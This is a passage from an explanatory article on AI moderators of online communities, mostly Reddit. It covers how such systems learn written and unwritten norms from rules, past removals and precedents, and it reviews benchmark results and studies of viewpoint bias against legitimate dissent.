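# AI moderators, community norms and the suppression of dissent

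## Communities, their norms and the pressure to conform

An AI moderator is a system that uses a trained classifier or a language model to judge whether posts in an online community break the community's standards, and flags, holds or removes those that do. Older moderation software matches posts against fixed lists of words. An AI moderator works from the community's written rules, from a log of what its moderators removed and kept in the past (the removal record), or from both. Communities differ greatly in what they tolerate, and some tolerate little disagreement, so a system that copies a community accurately may copy its intolerance too. The same system also removes abuse, which drives people out of discussions, so automated moderation can either narrow or widen what members dare to write.

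*The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) quotes a comment from a large collection that moderators on the discussion site Reddit had removed. Its writer asks how something was disrespectful or hateful and whether moderators would also have removed a criticism of homophobia connected with Christianity, and calls the treatment unfair. The comment contains no insult or threat. The researchers had trained a separate classifier on the removals from each of 100 communities. The classifier for r/creepyPMs, a support forum for people who have received unwelcome private messages, predicted that moderators there would remove the comment, while those for other communities generally predicted that it would not be removed. The researchers categorized it under a norm against undermining an author's opinions or arguing with them.

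An AI moderator at r/creepyPMs would probably remove such a comment if it followed past removals, but not if it applied a rule against hate and harassment, because nothing in the wording breaks that rule. There is still a decent case for removal, since someone who comes for support after being harassed may not want to defend their feelings to a stranger. That case could hold even if the forum has never explained it to its members.

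### How a subreddit works

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and volunteer moderators. Anyone can open one. Reddit's employees, known as admins, enforce site-wide policies and can ban a whole subreddit, but the volunteers make most decisions about what belongs in a discussion. Members' votes determine how prominently a post or comment appears. Readers who scroll far enough can still find a comment with many downvotes, but when a moderator removes a comment, "[removed]" replaces its text.

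Reddit reports that its members created 2.2 billion posts and comments between July and December 2025, and that moderators removed over 81 million of them, a little under 4 percent. Automated systems carried out 68.6 percent of those removals, so people have already handed much of this work to software. The total includes off-topic and badly formatted posts, so it doesn't measure how much opinion was suppressed.

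For years the main moderation software on Reddit has been AutoModerator, or Automod. Moderators give it a list of words, websites or types of account, and it removes whatever matches or sets it aside for a human to review. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 moderators about Automod. They reported that moderators relied heavily on it and needed audit tools to help tune it.

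Automod matches strings of letters regardless of what the sentence means. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) found that it had removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for a ban on transgender topics included "tren". Another commenter set off a racism filter by jokingly calling themselves a "europoor". The study covered five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, with 4.3 million actions, 44.1 percent of them taken by bots. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which two or more moderators, human or automated, made opposing decisions on the same comment. In 87 percent of the disputed sequences a bot acted first and a human last, and in nearly all of those the human restored what the bot had removed. Wrongly removed comments are restored only if somebody checks them. The subreddits had volunteered to publish their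 logs and lean towards political and controversial subjects, so the rates may not hold for Reddit as a whole.

Reddit is now moving enforcement from word lists to language models that check a post against the intent of a rule, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). A model that can interpret a whole sentence should have little trouble with a word like "entrenched", but it may have more trouble with a sentence that it interprets correctly and the community dislikes.

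### Norms at three scales

A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour in a community, and a rule is a norm that the community has written down and published. Members learn the unwritten norms by reading other people's posts, watching the votes and occasionally dealing with a moderator. Outsiders find these norms harder to learn, which is why Chandrasekharan's team looked for them in the content that moderators had removed.

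The researchers collected public Reddit comments as they were posted, from May 2016 to March 2017, then checked each one after 24 hours and kept those that moderators had removed. They discarded replies to removed comments, since moderators often remove these along with the parent comment, and excluded smaller and non-English subreddits. That left 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits. They trained a classifier for each subreddit on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. The average F1 score, which combines the share of removals a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 71.4 percent, well above guessing but far from reliable.

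The researchers then ran all 100 classifiers over all 2.8 million comments to estimate how each subreddit would have treated comments posted elsewhere. They inferred a "macro" norm, one that holds across most of the site, where at least 96 classifiers agreed on removal. Subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree with one another formed six clusters, and the norms peculiar to a cluster are "meso" norms. The norms of the four subreddits that resembled no others are "micro" norms. To put the norms into words, three annotators read ten comments from each of 100 machine-sorted topics and wrote down what seemed to be wrong with them. They could not tell for 32 topics. The rest yielded 8 macro, 21 meso and 15 micro norms.

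Racist and homophobic abuse violates a macro norm. Links to illegal live streams violate a meso norm shared by a cluster of six subreddits, most of them about games. On r/askscience, a question-and-answer forum, moderators remove theories that people half remember from high-school science. They are enforcing a micro norm that hardly any other community would want.

Disagreement appears at all three levels. The macro violations include criticism of moderators and opposing views about Donald Trump, for or against depending on the subreddit. The example comments for both are abusive, however, so the abuse may explain the removals just as well as the opinion does. The meso level is more troubling. In two clusters that together hold 49 of the 100 subreddits, the annotators listed disagreeing with other people and criticising their opinions as a violation. The writer of the example comment is courteous,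 seeing the other person's point but saying they would approach the matter differently.

The labels are too uncertain to establish that half of Reddit's big communities forbid polite disagreement. They rest on classifiers' predictions, the annotators saw the comments without the surrounding threads, and removals by humans and Automod are mixed together. The same procedure labeled "excessive hedging" a violation in the largest cluster, which suggests that some labels may describe how people write in threads that end badly rather than anything a moderator objected to. A model that learns from this record will still treat a courteous objection removed for its opinion the same as one removed for an unrelated reason, because both carry the same label.

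### What communities write down

Most of the norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found did not appear in the subreddits' published rules. At the time, roughly half of all subreddits had no explicit rules. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities that accounted for about two thirds of Reddit's activity between April 2018 and December 2023. The median community had seven rules. The smallest communities averaged 4.32 rules and the largest averaged 9.26.

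Nearly 90 percent of the communities had some rule about the content of posts. Rules against spam, off-topic and low-quality material appeared in 74.52 percent and rules about respect for others in 72.15 percent, while only 20.14 percent had a rule on divisive subjects such as politics. Most rulebooks deal with manners and quality, so an AI moderator that applied them literally would seldom have grounds to remove a polite contrary opinion. But "low quality" and "disrespectful" are vague enough that a moderator who is tired of an argument can apply either label to it, and a model can learn to do the same.

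Not every community works out its own rules. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) tracked the rule pages of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023 and sorted them into seven governance regimes, from minimalist to strict. In 2011–2013, new communities most often started with the minimalist regime, which has few rules, but later ones increasingly started with a ready-made set of rules on civility or content. Communities moved to a more heavily regulated regime 1,160 times and to a lighter one 796 times. The paper calls this drift irreversible, which seems a strong word given that about two in five moves were towards lighter regulation.

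Size was the most consistent predictor of a new rule, with communities adding rules as they grew, whatever their neighbours were doing. Rules also spread between subreddits on similar topics and, for certain kinds of rule, through moderators who served in several subreddits. Van Koevering and colleagues found no sign that prestigious subreddits influenced the rules of the rest. Communities with many users in common tended, if anything, to have different rules. A subreddit may therefore have borrowed some of its rules from people who were trying to settle other disputes, and an AI moderator that takes the wording literally will apply it to arguments the original writers never had in mind.

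### Legitimate dissent

Legitimate dissent is disagreement with a community's prevailing view that breaks none of its rules on topic or conduct. Suppose most members of a cycling subreddit want helmets to be compulsory. A comment arguing that the evidence for compulsion is weak is legitimate dissent. If the comment also contains an insult, it breaks a rule on conduct, though the opinion is the same. A complaint about parking charges in the same thread is off topic. A comment from someone who doesn't care about helmets and wants to make cyclists angry is trolling, even if its wording is identical to the first comment's.

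Human moderators also have trouble telling trolling from sincere dissent. Among comments with a recorded reason for the moderators' action, Alipour and colleagues found that trolling accounted for almost 10 percent of disputed cases and 5 percent of undisputed ones. They connect such disputes with intent that a reader cannot see directly. Some objections are attempts to provoke, but a community used to trolls may come to read every objection that way.

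Under this definition, an unwritten norm against disagreeing does not make disagreement illegitimate, however consistently moderators enforce it. A written rule that forbids an opinion as such is not a rule about topic or conduct, so a comment that breaks only that rule still counts as dissent. A definition cannot settle the harder question of whether a support group or a political party's fan forum may adopt such a rule anyway. There are also borderline cases, such as a ban on "helmet debates". The ban is a rule on topic and applies to everyone, but members who already have the majority on their side do not need the debate to win support.

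### Conformity pressure and the spiral of silence

Conformity pressure is anything that makes members expect a penalty for departing from the prevailing view. On a subreddit, the penalty may be downvotes, hostile replies, a removal or a ban. Moderators can add to the pressure without meaning to. Someone who sees "[removed]" in an argument cannot tell whether the missing comment contained an insult or an unpopular opinion unless a moderator explains. Explanations are scarce even in moderators' own logs. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments had an interpretable reason.

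The best-known account of what such pressure does over time is the spiral of silence, which the German public-opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann put forward in the 1970s. Her argument runs as follows:

1. People fear isolation, so they keep an eye on which opinions those around them hold and which seem to be gaining ground.
2. Those who believe that their view is winning speak up readily. Those who believe that it is losing tend to keep quiet.
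3. The first view now comes up more often than its real share of supporters would warrant, and the second less often.
4. Everyone goes on judging the state of opinion by what they hear, so the losing side looks weaker still and more of its supporters fall silent.
5. In the end one opinion prevails as the one that people can voice in public without fear of sanctions.

A minority view can look rarer than it is without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical subreddit of 100 members, 60 are on one side of a question and 40 on the other. If half of the majority comment but only a quarter of the minority do, a reader sees 30 comments against 10, and the minority appears to be 25 percent of the community instead of 40. If that impression discourages four of those ten from commenting, the minority's apparent share drops to about 17 percent.

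Noelle-Neumann's theory was about whole societies and their mass media, and it has had critics from early on. Fuchs et al. (1991), in *Determinanten oeffentlicher Kommunikationsbereitschaft*, found in a survey that people's readiness to speak in public was unrelated to whether they thought they were in the majority. Subreddits differ from her setting in ways that have opposing effects on the pressure to conform. Members write under pseudonyms and can leave easily, which ought to weaken the fear of isolation. But they do not have to guess at the climate of opinion, because the site shows a score beside each comment.

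An AI moderator ties this process to the removal record. Developers use moderators' past decisions to train a model or check its performance. When the model acts on new comments, some members appeal or rephrase, and some leave. Others stay but self-silence, which means they hold back a view they believe the rules permit because they expect disapproval. The comments members still post, and what the moderators and the model do about them, form a new record that developers may use to train the next model. A moderator can correct the record by restoring a comment, but only if somebody posted it. If the writer who complained of unfair treatment had decided not to post, there would have been nothing to remove, and a developer searching the record for signs of intolerance would have found one fewer.

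## How an AI moderator learns a community's norms

Developers can teach an AI moderator a community's norms by putting the written rules in its prompt, training it on what moderators removed, showing it earlier decisions on similar cases, or working out the unwritten criteria from the removal record and writing them down. A single system can combine several of these methods.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) defines the task as assigning each comment a number *y*. The community's rules are numbered 1 to *m*, and *y* is the number of the rule the comment breaks, or 0 if it breaks none. Deciding only whether *y* is 0 is easier than identifying the rule, and it is enough for removing a comment.

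Suppose the cycling subreddit has three rules: (1) stay on topic, (2) no insults, (3) no advertising. A polite argument against compulsory helmets should get *y* = 0, and the same argument with an insult should get *y* = 2. There is no value of *y* for a comment that breaks no rule but annoys most members. A moderator who removes such a comment must either cite a rule that doesn't fit or give no reason.

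Systems that learn from removals often estimate the probability that moderators would remove a comment, without identifying which rule it breaks. They act when that probability exceeds a decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a system leaves most doubtful comments alone. With a threshold of 0.5, it acts on any comment that it estimates moderators would more likely than not remove.

### Written rules in the prompt

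The simplest approach is to give a language model the community's written rules, the comment and perhaps the thread above it, and ask which rule the comment breaks, if any. The developer does not have to train a model, so even a new subreddit can use such a system, and an edited rule takes effect with the next comment.

According to Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, moderators write the rules in Reddit's Rules Hub and choose whether suspected violations flagged by its language models are sent to their review queue, filtered or removed outright. They can test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and check logs to see why the system acted. The choice of setting matters a great deal to somebody with an unpopular opinion, because a person looks at a queued item before deciding, while nobody may look at one removed outright unless the writer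 complains.

Reddit tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities and opened it to newly created subreddits in August 2026. The company said that it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. In September, according to a changelog reproduced in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), Reddit extended access to communities that had no Automod configuration and to moderators who had recently joined an early-access program. The same update improved the models to handle kinds of rules they had not supported before. Reddit warned that some rules that had been off might now turn on, and promised to contact affected communities first.

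Rules Hub therefore enforces only the rules that its models can currently handle, which may be a small part of a rulebook. One moderator complained on r/modnews, Reddit's forum for announcements to moderators, that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules, and that "Automod is load bearing". Scott reports the complaint in *Reddit mods*, along with a concession from Reddit's vice president of community that the tool was "not even close" to replacing Automod, though migration was still the goal. According to The Next Web, Reddit has said it will not change existing enforcement until it has tested the replacements with moderators.

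One moderator's count is not a survey, but automating only some of a community's rules can change how it works, even if the model applies those rules correctly. If the software enforces the rule on insults within seconds while the rule on citing evidence waits for a volunteer, members will find tone policed more strictly than evidence, even though no moderator chose this.

In *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, Hutchinson (2026) suggests that false positives may increase as human moderators do less of the assessment themselves, though he expects Reddit's promised human oversight to keep the tool useful. These are forecasts, and a public benchmark is the best source for measurements of how well models apply subreddits' rules.

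### How well models apply the rules they are given

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) contains 13,371 violations of 2,885 different rules from 1,989 subreddits. The researchers searched about 9 million public comments by moderators for those telling a member which rule they had broken. Software kept the comments that closely resembled exactly one of the subreddit's rules, and a language model then discarded those in which the moderator was only discussing a rule. They paired every violation with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had replied to, and treated that comment as compliant.

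The models received the subreddit's description, its rules and varying amounts of context, then chose either the rule a comment broke or "No rules broken". Half of the comments count as compliant, so a program that always answers "No rules broken" scores 50 percent. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, scored 57.7 percent at best. The best of the smaller open-weight Qwen models scored 52.4 percent, and several scored below 50 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0 percent when given only the comment and the rules, so the thread, the original post and the labels showing who was speaking added less than three points. Making it reason for longer had no significant effect.

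Kachwala and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's performance as only slightly better than a trivial baseline. That is accurate but understates the difference a little, because the baseline never catches a violation, while GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 43.3 percent of them. If a missed violation counts twice as much as a wrongly flagged comment, the baseline's score falls to 33.3 percent, while GPT-5.2's falls only to 52.9 percent.

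GPT-5.2 cleared only 72.1 percent of the compliant comments and assigned a violation to most or all of the rest, which is more worrying for legitimate dissent. Moderators remove about 4 percent of posts and comments across Reddit. If 40 of 1,000 comments broke a rule, a system that wrongly flagged 27.9 percent of the other 960 would flag about 268 compliant comments. Even if it caught all 40 violations, 87 percent of its flags would be mistakes.

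The rate on an ordinary subreddit should be lower than that, because the compliant comments in the benchmark are hard cases. They come from discussions in which somebody else broke a rule, and the researchers preferred comments with low vote scores. But legitimate dissent also tends to appear in unpopular comments in threads that have already gone wrong. The benchmark does not separate dissent from other compliant comments, so it cannot show whether dissenters fare worse than average.

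Accuracy varied with the kind of rule. GPT-5.2 scored 69 percent on civility and 63 percent on self-promotion, but 47 percent on rules requiring evidence, 44 percent on relevance and 43 percent on low effort. The researchers suggest that models do better on universal rules than on those that require local knowledge. The statistical support is thin. Across the models they tested, the correlation between how widespread a kind of rule was and how accurately the model applied it ranged from 0.11 to 0.40, and was statistically significant for only one size of Qwen.

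A more likely explanation is that rules with nearly the same wording require different things. What counts as off topic or low effort depends on the subreddit, and one-line rules seldom define it.

A model can also misidentify which rule a comment broke, as in a case from r/santamonica, a forum for the Californian city. One of the forum's rules forbids members to accuse others of being paid shills merely for disagreeing with them. In an argument about the redevelopment of a hotel, one member told another "You must work for Dell", then crudely insulted Dell himself. According to the benchmark, this broke the rule on shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule on respecting other members, and its reasoning concerned only the insult. Either rule would have led to the comment's removal. But the rule on shills protects people who disagree, and a model that reacts mainly to rude words might let through the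 same accusation from someone who doesn't swear.

Some of the models' apparent errors may be due to flaws in the benchmark. The moderators' comments date from before March 2023, but the rules are those that Reddit displayed in November 2025, so some members may be labelled as breaking rules that did not exist when they wrote. The researchers also had to leave out comments whose text was no longer available, which skews the collection towards mild violations that a moderator answered in public. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.2, and they may well do better with the same prompt, but even a stronger model cannot infer a convention that the moderators never wrote down and the thread does not reveal.

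### Fine-tuning on past removals

Fine-tuning uses moderators' past decisions to teach a model norms that aren't written down. A developer takes a model that already handles language well and shows it comments that moderators removed and comments that they kept. The model predicts whether each comment was removed, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly whenever the prediction is wrong. After many rounds, the developer tests the model on comments it has not seen. For each comment, the model gives either a verdict or a probability of removal.

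A model can learn a community's norms from its moderators' past decisions without being given the rules. It can learn an unwritten norm as readily as a written one if moderators enforced it often enough to leave a pattern. Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained 100 classifiers this way. Many subreddits, however, have too few removals to train their own classifier. According to Mazzoni and Failla, Crossmod, a 2019 system for Reddit, used moderators' decisions in other communities to advise the moderators of communities with little data.

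Reddit uses this approach. *Reddit introduces AI tool to filter out harassment* (2024) describes a filter built on a language model that Reddit trained on moderators' actions and on content that its enforcement teams and internal tools had removed. The filter therefore learned partly from the output of earlier software, including any mistakes nobody had corrected.

*SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared small models fine-tuned on the removals of particular subreddits with much larger general-purpose models, and found that the small ones did better on average. Moderation on r/AskHistorians helps to explain why. Moderators there remove answers that are too short or too casual for a forum meant for expert history. A model checking for abuse would find nothing wrong with a friendly two-sentence answer about Roman roads, but a model trained on thousands of such removals would learn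 to flag it.

The general-purpose models in that comparison, which included GPT-4o, are old by now, so newer ones may have closed the gap. The removals date from 2016 and 2017, and subreddits have added and rewritten many rules since then. A model trained on those removals will keep enforcing the earlier standard until someone retrains it, even if moderators relax the written rule.

Training a separate model for each subreddit would also be a lot of work for a site with more than 100,000 communities. *MoMoE* (2025), by Goyal and colleagues, proposes a shared set of specialist models and four operations on them:

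1. *Allocate* decides how much weight each specialist should have for the comment in hand.
2. *Predict* obtains a verdict from the specialists.
3. *Aggregate* combines their verdicts into one.
4. *Explain* writes a reason for the moderator to read.

One version of the system uses specialists in seven communities, and the other uses specialists in five kinds of norm violation. On 30 subreddits that the specialists had not seen in training, the best variants of the two versions reached F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.67 respectively, where 1 is perfect. This makes the system useful to a community with no moderation record of its own, but its decisions will also reflect the norms of other communities. If one specialist was trained on a subreddit that removes criticism of its favourite politician, its vote may count in a subreddit that welcomes such criticism. The system's explanation would not necessarily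 reveal this, because the system writes it after reaching the verdict. A reason such as "disrespectful to other members" can sound sensible even when the system removed a comment because it resembled opinions disliked in another forum.

Fine-tuning can give a model a bias against an opinion even when no moderator has that bias. Suppose that opponents of compulsory helmets lose their tempers more often than supporters, and that moderators remove only comments with insults. They remove 40% of comments containing the phrase "personal choice", compared with 10% of all comments in the subreddit. The phrase therefore helps predict removal, and a model that relies on it will give a polite comment about personal choice a higher probability of violation than a polite comment on the other side. If the removal threshold falls between those probabilities, the model will remove only the first comment.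 More training examples of polite opposition would help, if members have posted enough of them. Moderators' own political leanings may add to the bias, but it's impossible to distinguish the two causes using removal labels alone.

### Precedents

A precedent is an earlier moderation decision shown to a model as a guide to a new case. The model's parameters do not change. When a comment comes in, a search program converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the stored comments whose numbers are closest. The program adds those comments and the moderators' decisions on them to the prompt, and the model then judges the new comment.

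Mazzoni and Failla tested the method on PluRule. They used two "System One Models", Jev and Laya, which take instructions in ordinary language but return a choice and its probability rather than a written answer. Each comment came with the five most similar precedents from the same subreddit. The clearest comparison is between a model given all the rules and one given the precedents as well, since both choose from the same list of answers.

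In the six subreddits with the most data, precedents raised Jev's exact-match accuracy, the share of comments for which it gave exactly the right answer, by 12.35 percentage points. Its recall of the violated rule rose from 37.1 to 62.3 percent. The six include r/changemyview and r/israelpalestine, where people go to argue, as well as forums for Excel users and Pokémon traders.

| What Jev received | Exact answer, six subreddits | Broken rule named | Compliant comment cleared | Exact answer, full test set | Broken rule named | Compliant comment cleared |
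|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 52.7% | 37.1% | 68.3% | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| All rules and precedents | 65.1% | 62.3% | 67.8% | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Precedents only | 72.5% | 63.9% | 81.1% | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% |

Almost all of the improvement from precedents in the six subreddits came from identifying broken rules. Jev cleared 68.3 percent of compliant comments without precedents and 67.8 percent with them, so it wrongly flagged nearly a third of them either way. Precedents helped the system catch offenders, but they gave no added protection to members who expressed permitted but unpopular opinions.

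The gain shrank to 5.20 points on the full test set, which covers nearly 2,000 subreddits, probably because precedents were scarce. Kachwala and colleagues put subreddits with a single violation into the test set only, so 1,128 communities, and about 40 percent of the test pairs, had no earlier decision to retrieve. The shortage also explains the odd figures for precedents alone. In that condition the model could choose only "No rules broken" or a rule that the retrieved violations had broken, so it had to let the comment pass when there were no violations to retrieve.

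Precedents hardly helped Laya, whose accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the six large subreddits and rose by 1.4 on the full test set. Mazzoni and Failla tested only these two models with precedents, so a stronger general-purpose model might make better use of them. The test in the large subreddits may also slightly overstate the method's benefit. The researchers withheld the pair that contained the comment under test, but they don't mention restricting the search by date, so some of Jev's "precedents" may be later decisions that a live system could not have had.

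Once Jev had the precedents, adding the text of the rules made little difference. With answers limited to the rules found among the precedents, its accuracy in the six subreddits was 72.5 percent without the written descriptions of those rules and 71.1 percent with them. A separate test used Facebook's hate-speech policy, which the dataset divides into 41 categories. The researchers replaced the category names with arbitrary codes, so Jev could learn from a precedent only that a similar sentence belonged to, say, category K. Jev chose exactly the right answer for 52.5 percent of sentences with the codes and 50.9 percent with readable names.

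A model that does as well with meaningless codes must be working largely from resemblance between cases, so the choice of precedents is very important. Mazzoni and Failla point out that the difficult part of following precedent in law is deciding which features make two cases relevantly alike. An AI moderator relies on textual similarity for this, and may treat two comments against compulsory helmets as close matches even though only one contains an insult. If moderators have also removed a few polite comments against helmets, the search may return those as well. The experiments did not test precedents that contradicted a written rule, but the results give little reason to expect that the model would follow the rule instead.

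A clear advantage of precedents over fine-tuning is that a human moderator can see which past decisions the system was given and delete a wrong one without retraining the system. Moderators still have to review those decisions, however. Mazzoni and Failla caution that precedents may reproduce past inconsistency or bias, and that being able to trace them makes the risk visible but doesn't remove it.

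Jev also gives a confidence level for each decision, which could help moderators decide where to look. In the six large subreddits, with both rules and precedents, its confidence was at least 80 percent in 45 percent of decisions, and 79.5 percent of those were right. On the full test set, 67.6 percent of its confident decisions were right. A community that let Jev act alone whenever it was confident would therefore get about one in five of those decisions wrong at best and one in three at worst. Sending those comments to a review queue seems much more reasonable.

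### Extracting the unwritten criteria

The removal record can also be used to describe what moderators have been doing, and people can read that description before any system enforces it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues did this by hand when their annotators labeled groups of removed comments.

*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), by Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, presents an automated method that turns a subreddit's past moderation decisions into a table of words and phrases, each scored for how strongly it is associated with removal. Adding up the scores for a new comment predicts whether it would be removed. The researchers found that such tables could match the performance of neural moderation models, which are much harder to inspect. The tables also showed that communities with apparently similar norms enforce them differently, for instance in the language they tolerate.

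This is probably the most useful of the four approaches for a community worried about its own intolerance. If "personal choice" had a high score in the cycling subreddit's table, its moderators would have to ask why. They could read the removed comments to see whether insults or opinions were responsible, and then write a rule, change their practice or delete the phrase from the table. A fine-tuned model might have learned the same association without anyone noticing.

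One weakness of the table as an enforcement tool is that phrases lose their context, as "entrenched" did in the Automod filter, although scores that depend on many phrases should be less brittle than a single forbidden string. The table also can't distinguish a norm that members would defend from a habit of two moderators who were active that year. If a developer turns the table's high-scoring phrases into written criteria for a prompt, that habit becomes a rule even though nobody discussed it.

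### What "accuracy" measures

All these results come from comparing a system's output with moderators' past actions. In the removal record, the correct answer for a comment is "remove" if moderators removed it and "keep" if it stayed up. In PluRule, the correct answer is the rule that a moderator appeared to cite. High accuracy therefore shows that a system agrees with past moderators, but not that it applied the written rules properly or that members would approve of its decisions.

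The quality checks on the data have the same limit. Three of PluRule's researchers read 100 of the moderators' comments and worked out which rule each moderator meant. The automatic labels matched their answers in 96 cases. This is good evidence that the benchmark records moderators' stated reasons correctly, but the check did not test whether the members had broken the rules.

The label for a comment that stayed up is even less reliable, because a moderator may have read and approved the comment or may never have seen it. Moderators also overrule one another and their bots, as in the disputed cases that Alipour and colleagues studied. In such cases, the labels used to train and test the system depend on whether the developer treats the first or the last decision as correct.

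AI moderators are usually scored on how often they agree with human moderators' past decisions, which can favor a model that suppresses dissent. Suppose a test set from a cycling subreddit contains 100 comments, of which moderators removed 50. Forty of those broke the written rules with insults or advertising, but ten were polite objections to compulsory helmets that broke no rule. The 50 comments left up all followed the rules. A model that copies the moderators perfectly scores 100 percent, while one that applies the written rules perfectly keeps the ten objections and scores 90 percent. A developer who had only these scores would deploy the first model, which removes the objections.

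## What past removals reveal about moderators' treatment of disagreement

The ten polite objections in that test set are invented. Whether real removal records contain similar ones depends on how moderators have treated people they disagree with. Viewpoint bias occurs when moderators or their software treat posts differently because of the opinion expressed rather than conduct. Researchers have looked for it in large collections of removals and in experiments where ordinary people moderate a forum. They have generally found some, though not always enough to concern them.

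### Political removals on local subreddits

Huang, Choi and Wan (2024) studied removed comments from 1.2 million Reddit users in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*. They estimated political leanings from both what people wrote and the network around them. They found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that differed from their own political orientation.

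The communities were more than a hundred local subreddits, according to *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, Godfrey's (2024) interview with Huang. *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits* (Çıtak, 2024) puts the number of comments at more than 600 million. It also reports that the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62 on a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat). Huang told Godfrey that the bias was not limited to one side.

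A city's subreddit is a good place to look for viewpoint bias because it has no obvious reason to prefer one party's opinions, whereas a subreddit for a politician's supporters may have a rule against criticising the politician. Huang and colleagues found that removals depended on whether the commenter and the moderator disagreed. A difference in rudeness would not explain this. If conservatives swore more than liberals everywhere, moderators of both persuasions would remove more conservative comments.

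Other explanations are still possible. The average scores suggest that moderators and members tend to lean the same way, so someone who disagrees with a local forum's moderators probably disagrees with most of its members too. That person may get into more arguments and attract more reports, and people may write more aggressively where most readers are against them. "Significantly more likely" also need not mean much more likely, because even a tiny gap would be statistically significant in a collection this large.

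The researchers then ran a simulation, which indicated that politically biased removals intensify echo chambers. But the direct effect of deleting comments may be quite small. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 comments in the cycling subreddit support compulsory helmets and 200 oppose them, and that moderators remove 4 percent of the supporters' comments and 8 percent of the opponents'. Opponents wrote 20 percent of the comments posted and 19.3 percent of those left up, a change no reader would notice, but they wrote a third of those removed. If a model were trained on equal numbers of removed and kept comments, opposition to helmets would be much more common among the removals, and the model could use it to predict which comments moderators remove.

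For the threads to change much, opponents would have to stop commenting. Huang and colleagues found some evidence that they do. They used matching, which compares people who are alike in other respects, and concluded that a removal had a chilling effect on a person's later political comments in the same community. But the removal may not have been the cause, since someone who posts in a temper may go quiet afterwards anyway. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) found that members of r/ChangeMyView changed their behaviour in several ways after a removal. For three of the hypotheses it tested, however, a second analysis designed to isolate the effect of the moderators' action did not attribute the changes to the removal.

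### Experiments on deleting opponents' comments

Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues (2020), in *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, avoided many of these difficulties by choosing the comments on their own. In three experiments, they asked Americans for their position on abortion or guns and measured their identity fusion, which is how closely a person's sense of self is tied to a cause. People scored high if they agreed with statements about being "one with" their position.

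Two weeks later the same people received what looked like an unrelated job. A discussion site had received complaints about inappropriate comments, and the participants were asked to recommend which ones to delete. There were comments on both sides, and some were offensive. For the experiment on guns, the researchers wrote an offensive and an inoffensive version of each comment, so some participants saw a statement about the right to bear arms on its own and others saw it with an insult attached.

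In all three experiments, participants removed more of the comments that opposed their cause. The last two columns of the table show that gap for people one standard deviation above and below the average level of fusion.

| Experiment | Opposing comments removed | Agreeing comments removed | Gap, strongly fused | Gap, weakly fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, 2017 (223 people) | 25.6% | 20.4% | 13.8 points | 0.4 points |
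| Abortion, 2019 (540 people) | 32.4% | 20.6% | 17.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Guns, 2020 (371 people) | 37.0% | 27.9% | 12.9 points | 6.4 points |

Whether a comment was offensive affected removals far more than the opinion it expressed. In the 2019 experiment participants removed 47 percent of the offensive comments and 6 percent of the inoffensive ones, and in 2020 the figures were 58 and 7 percent. But fusion increased the bias against opposing comments even when they were inoffensive. Each standard deviation of fusion widened the gap in removal rates between opposing and agreeing inoffensive comments by two or three percentage points, a fair amount when people removed only 6 or 7 percent of such comments overall. These removals matter most for legitimate dissent because offensive language can't explain them.

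Neither political side was consistently more biased. Opponents of abortion rights showed the larger bias in 2017, the two sides did not differ significantly in 2019, and supporters of gun control showed the larger bias in 2020. Ashokkumar and colleagues suggest that people censor more when they feel their cause is under threat. The 2020 result may instead reflect differences in how offensive the comments were. In the sample comments, the offensive gun-rights posts contain very crude insults to the reader's intelligence, while the gun-control posts are somewhat milder. If the full set of comments had a similar imbalance, it would also have inflated the average gap, because four fifths of the participants supported gun control. The link between fusion and bias is more reliable because it held when the researchers controlled for participants' side.

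The participants were less willing to ban a user than to remove a comment. In 2019, 21.3 percent wanted to ban the user who had posted all the opposing comments, compared with 15.4 percent who wanted to ban the user on their own side. The difference in 2020 was smaller and not statistically significant, and fusion didn't reliably predict a preference for banning opponents.

The participants were online survey workers moderating a forum they had never seen, with no colleagues to overrule them and little guidance on what "inappropriate" meant. Experienced moderators might do better. But people who volunteer to run a forum for a cause are probably more fused with that cause than the average survey worker, and the experiments suggest that such people are the most biased.

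### A debate group on a knitting site

Members of political forums often accuse moderators of bias. In *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, Shen, Yoder and colleagues (2018) checked one such accusation against the moderators' actions in Big Issues Debate, a group on Ravelry, a social network for people who knit, crochet, weave and spin. Most members were liberal, and conservatives said the moderators treated them unfairly. One complained of being outnumbered "50 to 1 (at the very least)".

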